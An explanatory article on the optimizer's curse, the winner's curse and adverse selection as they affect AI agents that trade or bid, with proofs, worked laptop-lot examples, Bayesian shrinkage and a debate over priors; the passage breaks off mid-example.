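# The optimizer's curse and adverse selection in AI agents that trade or bid

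## What goes wrong when an agent acts on its highest estimate

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It affects people, firms and programs that choose between options by comparing uncertain estimates. Adverse selection is a related problem from economics, in which a buyer or seller gets worse trades than average because better-informed people on the other side choose which of its offers to accept. Both are relevant to AI agents that trade or bid, meaning programs that buy advertising space, quote share prices, tender for contracts or purchase goods with little human involvement in each deal.

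An agent that trades or bids often lists the options open to it, estimates the value of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose a company that refurbishes laptops runs an agent to buy used machines in lots of a hundred. Each morning the agent reads the sellers' listings, predicts what each lot will sell for after repair, subtracts the asking price, and buys the lot with the largest predicted margin. The procedure is the same whether the prediction comes from a statistical model or from a language model instructed to appraise the listing. The company can lose money this way even if the predictions are right on average.

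### Values, estimates and errors

The price a lot will fetch depends on things nobody can predict exactly, such as how many batteries fail. The lot's expected value is the average of the possible prices, each weighted by its probability. A lot that is equally likely to fetch $8,000 or $12,000 has an expected value of $10,000, even though $10,000 is not one of the possible prices.

The agent does not observe an option's true value, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) defines as the expected value an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. That paper, which seems to have given the effect its name, gives the example of an estimate from a $50,000 consulting project where the true value might cost millions to work out (reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). Every real agent likewise has only an estimate, which equals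 the true value plus an error.

Estimates can contain both random error and bias. Random error varies without any pattern from one estimate to the next, so the overshoots and undershoots cancel over many estimates. Bias persists across estimates. For example, an agent whose model leaves out shipping costs overvalues every lot by about the same amount. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes this distinction in a model of how errors pass through a chain of decisions, in which an evaluator brings a lasting bias to every judgment and adds new random error each time. Averaging several estimates of one lot reduces the random error but leaves whatever bias they share. A language model that appraises the same lot five times can therefore give five different figures that are all too high.

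An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero, but individual errors can still be large. An appraiser who is $3,000 too high on half the lots and $3,000 too low on the other half is unbiased. The standard error is roughly the typical size of the random error. If an unbiased estimate has a standard error of $1,000 and its errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within $1,000 of the true value.

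Disappointment is the chosen option's estimated value minus its actual value. On a single purchase it is mostly luck. Over hundreds of purchases the luck averages out, so any disappointment that remains needs another explanation.

### Auctions and quoted prices

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid under a first-price rule and the second-highest bid under a second-price rule. With bids of $100, $90 and $70, the winner pays $100 under the first-price rule and $90 under the second-price rule. *Auctions* (Rasmusen, 2006) explains that a first-price bidder has to gamble, because a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit if it does. In a second-price auction, the bid determines only whether the bidder wins, so a bidder who knows what the item is worth to it can bid that amount. In tenders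 for construction work, the lowest bid wins.

How the bidders' values relate to one another matters as much as the payment rule. A private value differs between bidders, and each bidder knows its own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where one person's willingness to pay is unrelated to anyone else's. A common value is the same for all bidders, but each estimates it differently. The Academy's example is a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell.

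Rasmusen distinguishes private from common values by asking whether a bidder would revise its own estimate after seeing the others'. A bidder for the diamond would, since all the dealers are estimating the same resale price, but a bidder for the dinner would not. Most real auctions involve both kinds of value. When a company bids for the right to extract natural gas, the size of the reservoir is a common value and the company's own extraction costs are a private one. For the laptop refurbisher, the resale price is common and the cost of its own repair workshop is private.

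In other markets, dealers post prices and wait. A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to both buy and sell. *"Ask" Price*, a glossary entry from the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines the bid as the highest price at which a market maker will buy a share and the ask as the lowest price at which it will sell. The dealer makes money from the difference, called the spread. "Bid" can therefore mean either an offer in an auction or a standing price at which a dealer will buy. An agent that posts a bid and an ask lets others decide whether to trade and in which direction.

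### Four faults

Four faults can leave an agent with less than it estimated. In each, someone selects deals in a way that favours those whose payoff the agent has overestimated. Three thought experiments distinguish the faults. The first removes everyone except the agent, the second gives the other parties no better information than the agent has, and the third prevents the other parties from learning from experience.

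| Fault | Who selects | No other party | Equally informed parties | Parties that never learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | The agent, among its own options | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Winner's curse | Rivals, by bidding less | Disappears | Remains, if each makes a separate estimate | Remains |
| Adverse selection | The counterparty, by accepting or declining | Disappears | Disappears, if they know nothing the agent does not | Remains |
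| Exploitation of the agent's errors | The counterparty, by changing what it offers | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |

The optimizer's curse can arise from an agent's own estimates alone. For example, an agent appraises ten lots on sale at the same price, each truly worth $10,000. Its estimates are unbiased, with a standard error of $1,000. It buys the lot with the highest estimate, $11,500, and resells it for $10,000.

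Each of those ten estimates was as likely to be too low as too high when the agent made it. But overestimated lots are more likely to reach the top of the list, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler attribute the disappointment to this selection, not to bias in the estimates. The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how noisy the estimates are, and it occurs even with one option if the agent may turn it down. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which analyses AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best-measured one, includes the case of a single harmful change with an unbiased measurement. The measurement is right on average across all trials, but too favourable in those where the system accepts the change.

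Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the agent's choice can still be sound even when the estimate behind it is too optimistic. If all ten estimates are equally reliable, the highest is still the sensible pick, and the harm comes from using $11,500 to set a budget or a maximum price. Uneven reliability can make the choice itself a poor one. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50, with almost no error. The labels on the other nine may be off by nearly 20 in either direction, and the highest of these is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

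The winner's curse arises among competing bidders. For example, an agent and seven other dealers bid for a lot that any of them could resell for $10,000, and each bids $500 less than its own estimate. The agent has the highest estimate, $11,400, so it wins with a bid of $10,900 and loses $900.

Here many bidders estimate the value of one item, whereas in the optimizer's curse one agent estimates the values of many. Arbuzov makes the same distinction. The agent would have lost the $900 even if this had been the only lot it ever considered. Its rivals unintentionally select which auctions it wins. They outbid it when its estimate is low and bid less than it does when its estimate is high, so it mostly wins auctions in which it overestimated. A second-price rule reduces the loss but does not eliminate it, because the second-highest of eight estimates is usually too high as well.

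The effect arises even when rivals know no more than the agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2021) traces it to his 1969 model of a symmetric auction, in which no bidder starts with an advantage. The effect does require bidders to form their estimates separately. If all eight ran the same model on the same data, they would all make the same error, and winning would be no evidence of its direction. Better-informed rivals make the problem worse, as the Academy notes. A bidder that knows its own private value for the item is safe, because others' low bids give it no reason to value the item less.

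Writers differ on what counts as a winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than it estimated. The narrower sense is overpayment by a winner who did not allow for the fact that winning implies a high estimate. This sense matters most to whoever bears the loss.

Adverse selection can occur even without rival bidders, if the seller knows more than the agent about what is being sold. Suppose the agent offers $10,000 for any lot that fits a certain description, because such lots are worth that much on average. Sellers who know their lots are worth $12,000 keep them, and sellers who know theirs are worth $8,000 accept.

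The agent's figure was correct for the whole class of lots, but the agent buys only some of them. Thaler describes a takeover problem that isolates this error. A buyer makes one offer for a company whose value depends on an oil exploration project. The seller learns the project's result before answering, and accepts any offer at or above the company's value under its current management. The seller doesn't need to be cunning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes a version of the game in which the seller is a simulation that follows this fixed rule.

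An agent that quotes prices faces adverse selection both when it buys and when it sells. If it bids $99 and asks $101 for a share, a trader with news that will raise the price to $105 buys from it at $101, and a trader with bad news sells to it at $99. The problem disappears when sellers know nothing about a lot that the agent doesn't, because they accept or decline for other reasons, such as a need for cash, and their answers are no evidence about the lot. If a seller has a separate estimate that is no better than the agent's, a milder adverse selection remains, because the seller accepts more readily when that estimate is low.

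A counterparty can also learn the agent's errors and adapt to them. The agent's model adds $1,500 to its estimate for any lot whose listing mentions a warranty, whatever the warranty is worth. After a few sales, a seller notices this and starts attaching a worthless warranty to every lot.

This seller has learned how the agent values laptops, but may know no more about the laptops themselves than the agent does. To exploit the agent, it needs either repeated dealings or an easy way to test the agent, and it needs an error that recurs. A bias will carry over to the next lot, but a random error won't, so the seller can exploit random errors only if it may resubmit the same lot until the agent gives a high estimate. The seller in the takeover problem applies the same rule to every offer, whereas a seller that learns changes what it puts on sale, so the agent's records no longer describe the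 current market. An auctioneer can do something similar by raising the minimum price towards what the agent has paid before.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

The names are a poor guide to which fault is at work. Wilson calls the winner's curse a case of adverse selection "affecting the winning bidder", and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), on auctions between language models, refers to the adverse selection "implicit in winning". *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* identifies its main result as the optimizer's curse, despite its title. The overlap is understandable because the mathematics is similar and all four faults can leave the agent with less than it estimated.

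The optimizer's curse and adverse selection need different remedies. Suppose the refurbisher finds that its agent's purchases bring in $1,500 less than estimated, and lowers every estimate by that amount. If the agent was choosing the best of ten honest listings, its estimates for what it buys are now about right. If the shortfall came from sellers who knew more about their lots than the agent did, its offers fall along with its estimates, and some owners of better lots stop selling to it. The lower estimates also give the seller with the worthless warranties no reason to stop attaching them.

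When suppliers correct for the winner's curse, they can worsen adverse selection for the buyer. *Winner's Curse Corrections Magnify Adverse Selection* considers a buyer who takes the lowest price from competing suppliers. Suppliers whose product costs more to make have reason to correct more, so they raise their prices further. Suppliers whose product costs less to make then win disproportionately often, and the buyer may end up with a worse quality problem than if no supplier had made the correction.

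## Working out how far the chosen option is overestimated

Finance researchers described the optimizer's curse decades before it had a name. In 1974 Brown noted that a company's estimates for the projects it adopts will look too optimistic, because the company turns down projects with low estimates. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) builds on that argument and cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, in which 80% thought revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Some blamed deliberate exaggeration and others inexperience. Selection could create the same impression even if every forecaster were honest and experienced, because a company learns the real revenue of only the projects it adopts.

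Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between estimate and outcome a "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler used the term in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where they proved that choosing the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates leads, on average, to an outcome worse than the estimate. They also argued that decision analysts had not appreciated the problem.

### The proof

Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let k be the option the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, and let m be the option that is truly best. The agent doesn't know which one m is. Then

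Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The expression on the left is the disappointment, leaving aside the luck of a single outcome. The first inequality holds because m is the best option, so μₘ is at least as large as μₖ. The second holds because the agent chose k, so Vₖ is at least as large as Vₘ. The expression on the right is the error in the estimate of the best option. Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment is never smaller than this error, so its average cannot be negative.

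The same reasoning doesn't make the chosen option's error average zero, because the errors help to decide which option the agent chooses.

Suppose the laptop refurbisher's agent compares two lots at the same asking price. One is worth $10,000 and the agent estimates it at $10,200. The other is worth $9,500, but the agent estimates it at $10,600 and buys it. The three expressions are then $1,100, $600 and $200.

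*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also shows that the average disappointment is positive unless the agent is certain to pick the best option, in which case it is zero. The proof assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed or whether they are related to one another, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on those details.

### The size of the overestimate

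Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is too high seven times in eight, because each estimate has an even chance of falling below zero and all three do so only one time in eight. Over all cases, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85.

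The average overestimate scales with the standard error. If three lots are each worth $10,000 and the agent's standard error is $1,000, it overestimates the one it buys by $850 on average.

The calculation for any number of options starts from the same observation. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n of them do is F(v)ⁿ. For standard normal errors, the average of the highest is

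n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. There is no general formula for this integral, so programs evaluate it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a table of the results for up to 200 options. For longer lists, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for up to 100 million.

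| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard errors | Chance that the highest estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | Almost 100% |

The overestimate grows more and more slowly as the list gets longer. An agent that scans a thousand lots overestimates its choice by about twice as much as one that scans ten. Halving the standard error halves the overestimate in dollars. An agent could do that by averaging four appraisals of each lot, provided their errors were independent. Its overestimate when choosing from a thousand lots would then be about the same as when choosing from ten lots appraised once each.

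### Errors that have a limit

Normally distributed errors can be any size, which is why the figures in the table keep rising. Some errors have a limit. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, there is an exact formula for the expected overestimate.

First rescale each error to run from 0 to 1, by adding ε and dividing by 2ε. The chance that one rescaled error is below u is simply u, so the chance that all n are below u is uⁿ. The density of the largest is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and its average is the integral of u × nuⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). Undoing the rescaling gives

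2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The same expression can be derived without calculus. The n errors divide the range from −ε to ε into n + 1 gaps, each 2ε/(n + 1) wide on average. The largest error is one gap below the top, so its average is ε − 2ε/(n + 1). If errors can reach $1,500 in either direction, the overestimate averages $500 for two equally good lots and $1,000 for five, and it never exceeds $1,500.

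The same formula applies to bidders' errors in a common-value auction. It also applies in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a strategy from rewards. Van Hasselt (2013) notes in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that such overestimates can lead to poor strategies there.

The shape of the error distribution matters more as the number of lots grows. Errors distributed uniformly between -$1,732 and $1,732 have the same $1,000 standard error as the normal errors above. With ten lots, the average overestimate is $1,417 for uniform errors and $1,540 for normal ones. With a thousand lots, it is $1,729 for uniform errors and $3,240 for normal ones.

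Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous can cause more overestimation than normally distributed errors. For example, an agent might appraise most lots well but occasionally read "10 units" as "100 units". *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) quotes an upper bound on the average overestimate from Aven (1985) that doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. When all n estimates have the same standard error, the bound is √(n − 1) standard errors. This is a loose limit, equal to 3 standard errors for ten options and almost 10 for a hundred.

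### Options that differ in value

The disappointment is greatest when all the options are equally good. It equals the error in the chosen option's estimate, so it can't exceed the largest error among the options. The agent always picks the option with the largest error when the true values are equal, but when they differ, it may pick an option with a smaller error because that option is better.

Smith and Winkler measured this by spacing out the true values of their three options evenly, with the middle one at zero. The disappointment figures in their 2006 article were wrong because of an error in their simulation. The table below uses the corrected figures from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

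| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Average disappointment, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The gap between options has to reach about two standard errors before the disappointment falls to a quarter of its maximum. The original figure for a gap of one standard error was 0.22, less than half the correct one. The old numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, and anyone relying on them would conclude that modest differences between options nearly eliminate the problem.

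A real agent rarely faces evenly spaced options. Arbuzov gives a formula for the case where the options' true values are normally distributed. Let λ be the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. The overestimate is the figure for equally good options multiplied by √(1 − λ). If the ten lots' true values have a standard deviation of $1,000, the same as the standard error, λ is one half and the overestimate falls from $1,540 to about $1,090. If their standard deviation is $2,000, λ is 0.8 and the overestimate is about $690.

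Prices tend to push a buying agent back towards the worst case. Sellers ask more for better lots, so the margins the agent compares can be close even when the lots are very different.

### Errors that options share

An agent's errors are often related because it uses some of the same assumptions for every option. Smith and Winkler show how this changes the overestimate, using two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1,000. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by $500 on average. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average error is zero. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the average overestimate is $1,000.

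Normal errors follow a similar pattern. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each error then has a part shared by all the options and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it can't change the ranking. The overestimate is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with uncorrelated errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

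This protection disappears if the agent can also choose to buy nothing. Suppose its forecast of next month's laptop prices is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The error affects every lot alike, so the agent still ranks the lots correctly. But it also compares them with keeping its money, whose value it knows exactly. It buys more on days when the forecast is too high, so the shared error leads it to overestimate the lots it buys, on average.

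Selecting options by a minimum standard therefore leads to overestimation, much as ranking them does. Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, makes this point about education policy, where officials who filter interventions by measured effect are likely to keep ones whose effect is overestimated. If every lot would really break even and the agent buys any lot with a positive estimated margin, it overestimates the margin on its purchases by 0.80 standard errors on average, almost as much as if it had picked the lot with the highest estimate out of three.

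### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

The optimizer's curse can make the forecast too high, the choice wrong, or both. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates the two errors through an identity in which the disappointment equals the highest estimate minus the best option's true value, plus the regret. The regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the earlier example with two lots, the $1,100 disappointment is the $600 by which the highest estimate was above the better lot's true value, plus $500 of regret.

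Some regret is unavoidable because estimates are noisy. If the estimates are all equally reliable and the agent had no reason beforehand to expect more from one option than another, adjusting them can't reduce that regret. Any sensible correction for luck, including the Bayesian one that Smith and Winkler propose, lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so the agent still chooses the same option.

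Berman and colleagues found support for this in simulations of experiments that compare two treatments on equal-sized groups. To keep regret low, they recommend picking the treatment with the higher raw average whenever the treatments really differ. To forecast how well the chosen treatment will do, they recommend a correction unless the difference between the treatments is large.

A wrong forecast can still be expensive, because the errors do not average out over many decisions. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes a 2007 paper, written with Rogard and Lu independently of Smith and Winkler, about plans with many separate choices between two options. Adding up the estimates of the chosen options overstates the value of the whole plan. If the refurbisher's agent picks the lot with the highest estimate from ten equally good lots 250 times a year, it overestimates the year's profit by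 about $385,000, even though no other way of using its estimates would have earned more.

When some estimates are noisier than others, an agent can also choose the wrong option, as with the boxes of gold coins. Arbuzov calculates what happens when ten bidders estimate the same item and the noisiest bidder's error is more than five times the most precise bidder's. The noisiest bidder has the highest estimate 20.5% of the time, and the most precise one 0.85% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for one agent choosing among ten equally good options, so it tends to choose the options it knows least about.

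That drift does no harm if the options are equally good, but it loses the agent money if the well-understood option is better. Suppose a seller has tested every machine in a lot, so the agent knows that the lot is worth exactly $10,500. The alternatives are untested lots worth $10,000 each, whose values the agent estimates with a standard error of $1,000. With one untested lot on offer, the agent picks the tested lot 69% of the time. With ten, it does so only 2.5% of the time, and the average value of what it buys falls from $10,346 to $10,012. If the untested lots varied in value, a longer list would contain better lots, which could offset some or all of the loss.

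An agent's estimates tend to be least reliable for options with few records, and searching for the highest prediction can easily lead it to one of those options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which an analyst fits a straight line to the results of randomly assigned treatments. The line is accurate over the data as a whole, but the treatment with the best prediction achieves nothing. The model is biased for certain treatments, so the proof above, which assumes unbiased estimates, doesn't apply. Choosing the highest prediction favors treatments whose predictions are too high, whether from bias or from random error. In this example, using one part of the data to choose the treatment and another to evaluate it does not remove the problem.

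Comparing an existing arrangement with a new one is a common case of unequal noise, because a company knows how well the existing one works. Rasmusen considers a manager whose current policy earns 100. New policies earn 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the staff can estimate a new policy's earnings with a standard error of 15. A new policy then needs an estimate of 110 for its expected earnings to match those of the current one. If the standard error is 40, it needs an estimate of 171.

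## Correcting the estimates before choosing

The manager in Rasmusen's example requires higher estimated earnings from an uncertain new policy than from one whose earnings the staff can predict well. An agent can apply the same caution to all its options by correcting each estimate before comparing them. The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options, with noisier estimates moving further.

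Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how the true values are likely to vary before the agent estimates any of them. The agent uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to combine the prior with the estimates and their standard errors. The result is a distribution of plausible true values for each option, and its mean, called the posterior mean, replaces the original estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes this remedy and calls it straightforward.

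For the laptop refurbisher's agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference group of lots similar to those on offer.
2. Estimate the average true value in that group and how widely the true values vary.
3. Shrink the estimate for each lot towards the group average.
4. Buy the lot with the highest shrunken estimate.

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors are independent, the formula for the third step is

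posterior mean = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value in the reference group, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard error of the estimate. The fraction is a weight between 0 and 1. When the error is small compared with the real differences between options, the weight is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the estimate. The weight falls toward 0 as the error grows relative to those differences.

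Suppose the agent compares two trades of a kind that breaks even on average, so m = 0. The true values of such trades have a standard deviation of $2,000, so τ = 2 in thousands of dollars.

| | Trade A | Trade B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 6 | 3 |
| Standard error | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Posterior mean | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Trade A has twice the estimate of trade B but half the posterior mean, so the agent should choose B.

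### Why the average disappointment disappears

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. Let V be the full set of estimates and μᵢ the true value of option i. The posterior mean of option i, pᵢ = E[μᵢ | V], is the average true value of that option across all the cases in which the agent would see exactly these estimates. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean.

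Once the estimates are known, so is k. Across all the cases with those estimates, the true value of option k therefore averages pₖ, and

E[pₖ − μₖ | V] = pₖ − E[μₖ | V] = pₖ − pₖ = 0

The average disappointment is zero for every possible set of estimates, so it is zero overall.

The same argument fails for raw estimates because an unbiased appraisal is right on average only over many appraisals of the same lot. When the agent chooses, it has one set of appraisals and doesn't know the true values behind them. The posterior mean averages over those unknown values.

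The correction also leads to better choices. Let j be the option with the highest raw estimate and k the option with the highest posterior mean. For any set of estimates, the expected gain from choosing k instead of j is the difference between their posterior means, pₖ − pⱼ, which can't be negative because pₖ is the highest.

A longer list leads to more overestimation, but the formula doesn't need a term for the number of options. The highest estimate in a longer list is usually further above the group average, so the formula reduces it by more. Suppose ten lots have true values with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the agent's standard error is also $1,000. The highest estimate is about $2,180 above the group average, and a weight of one half subtracts $1,090, which is the overestimate calculated earlier for this case. With a hundred lots, the highest estimate is about $3,550 above average,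 and the formula subtracts about $1,775.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises a puzzle. If τ is very large, the weight is almost 1, so the corrected estimates are almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the raw ones are supposed to lead to disappointment. But if true values really vary that much, the agent nearly always picks the best option, and the raw estimates lead to little disappointment in the first place. If the agent only assumes that they vary that much, the disappointment remains after the correction.

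With the ten lots, an agent that assumes τ is $2,000 when it is really $1,000 expects its chosen lot to be $1,740 better than average. The lot is actually $1,090 better, a disappointment of $650. If the agent assumes τ is $500, it expects $440, and the lot turns out $650 better than expected. It buys the same lot in each case because all the standard errors are equal. People who are unsure about a prior tend to make it too wide, so some disappointment usually remains after the correction.

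### Estimating the prior from the options

An agent can use empirical Bayes to estimate m and τ from the options themselves. It uses the average of the estimates as m. The estimates vary both because the options differ and because the estimates contain errors, so if the errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². The agent subtracts σ² to estimate τ², and sets τ² to zero if the result is negative. For example, if the estimates for a hundred lots have a standard deviation of $1,414 and each has a standard error of $1,000, then τ is about $1,000.

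Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied this method to a system of AI agents that read the conversations of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, and propose new versions of its instructions. In each of eight rounds, the researchers tested one to three new versions against the current one for about 48 hours. After excluding any version that did worse on safety or flattery, they adopted the one that most increased next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day. In one round no new version did better, so they kept the current one. Compounding the measured gains from the other seven rounds gave a total improvement of 29.4%.

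That total overstates the improvement because the researchers measured each winner with the same data they used to choose it. To correct the total, they fitted a prior to all 19 versions they had tested, including the losers. The average effect was a gain of 1.02%, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88%. The standard error of a single measurement averaged 3.05%, so most of the measured variation between versions was noise.

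| Round | Standard error | Weight | Measured gain | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 5 | 2.43% | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 2.16% | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07% | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The first round had the second-largest measured gain. The seventh round's measured gain was about half as large but far less noisy, so its shrunken gain is larger. Compounding the shrunken gains gives a total of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

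Zhu and colleagues also simulated the selection by drawing true effects from the fitted prior, adding noise and picking the winners. They recorded how much the winners' measured effects exceeded their true effects, and subtracting that excess gave a total gain of 11.1%. But the simulation relies on the same fitted prior, so it could not reveal an error in that prior. The 95% interval also treats the prior as exact, although they estimated it from only 19 versions. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but there was no control group, and Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation.

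A hierarchical model allows for uncertainty about the prior by giving m and τ their own probability distributions. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler's article and his own 2007 paper both use this approach. Accurately evaluating every branch of a plan with many choices would take large samples or long computing times, so Gelman and his co-authors evaluate a random sample of branches and use a hierarchical model to draw conclusions about the whole plan. In Smith and Winkler's version, the estimates shrink towards a weighted average of a prior guess at m and the average of the current estimates. An agent with only a few lots to compare can therefore still use its prior knowledge.

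### Where shrinkage goes wrong

Shrinking estimates toward the average of a mixed group can bias an agent's choices. Suppose half the lots come from companies replacing their office machines and earn $1,500 on average, while the other half come from sales of unclaimed luggage and lose $500 on average. Within each group, the true values and the agent's errors both have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the agent treats all the lots as one group, it shrinks an estimate of $2,000 to $1,500 wherever the lot came from. If it treated the two groups separately, it would shrink the same estimate to $1,750 for an office lot and $750 for a luggage lot. Using one group therefore makes the agent overvalue luggage lots and buy too many of them.

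Past purchases are also a poor reference group. The agent bought those lots because they looked good, and on average they were better than the others on offer. In the example with ten lots, their average value is $1,090 above the average for all lots. Using that higher average as m would make every shrunken estimate about $545 too high, even with the right τ.

**Heavy tails.** The normal formula shrinks all estimates with the same standard error by the same proportion, which can be badly wrong for extreme estimates. Suppose true margins average zero, and both the margins and the agent's errors usually have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the agent estimates one lot's margin at $10,000, the formula halves it to $5,000.

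If one appraisal in a hundred is badly wrong, with errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, this appraisal is almost certainly one of them, and the lot's expected margin is about $25. But if appraisals are never that wrong and one lot in a hundred is truly exceptional, with true margins that have a standard deviation of $20,000, the expected margin is about $9,975. Both markets produce the same distribution of estimates, so the agent can't tell from its estimates which market it is in. It needs records of what lots with extreme estimates sold for.

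Empirical Bayes does not correct an error that all options share. If an agent's forecast of laptop prices makes every lot look $800 too valuable, the average estimate is also $800 too high, so shrinking the estimates towards that average leaves the whole $800 in place. Taking m, the value the estimates are shrunk towards, from past resale prices helps, but with a weight of one half, $400 of the error remains.

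Errors shared across lots can also distort τ, because they add nothing to the differences between estimates. Suppose the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of $1,000, and half the variance of the errors is shared. The variance of the estimates across lots is then 1,500,000. Subtracting the full error variance of 1,000,000 gives a τ of about $710 instead of $1,000, so the agent shrinks its estimates too far.

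Shrinkage is less reliable when the agent has few options to compare. With two lots whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of $1,000, subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates gives zero or less 52% of the time. The agent then treats the lots as equally valuable and replaces both estimates with their average. With ten lots, this happens about 12% of the time. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

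### The objection that priors are arbitrary

Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that priors can solve the problem in general. In his essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records comparing its estimates with measured results. But most charitable projects have no such records, and many are the first of their kind.

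Chris Smith argues that people who make up a prior when they lack one are making what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, which means replacing a hard problem with a tidy method that requires something nobody has. In Smith's example, someone asks a group of atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists. Some might answer 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%. All these answers mean "unlikely", but they could lead to completely different decisions when multiplied by a large payoff.

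He also doesn't think that treating every possibility as equally likely is a safe way to express ignorance. If research shows that a vitamin works at one dose, asking an expert about triple the dose is better than assuming it is equally likely to have more or less than triple the effect. He recommends comparing several models, learning more about the subject, and choosing projects whose results arrive soon enough to test the estimates.

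The essay started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *[Link] The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). One defender of priors replied that people can always specify a prior, averaging several if they are torn between them, and that it is as hard to show that a particular prior is wrong as to show that it is right. The defender also argued that Chris Smith's recommendations are good advice for any uncertain estimate, even one for a project picked at random, and so have no special connection to the optimizer's curse. Smith answered that comparing models takes time and money, and that the curse makes it worth spending more of both.

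Another commenter pointed out that the no-disappointment proof holds for any prior, so it shows that the agent's expectations are consistent with its own assumptions, but not that they match the world. In the commenter's example, an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It has one coin that it knows lands heads 70% of the time, and eight fair coins. It doesn't know that the eight are fair, and treats every frequency of heads as equally likely.

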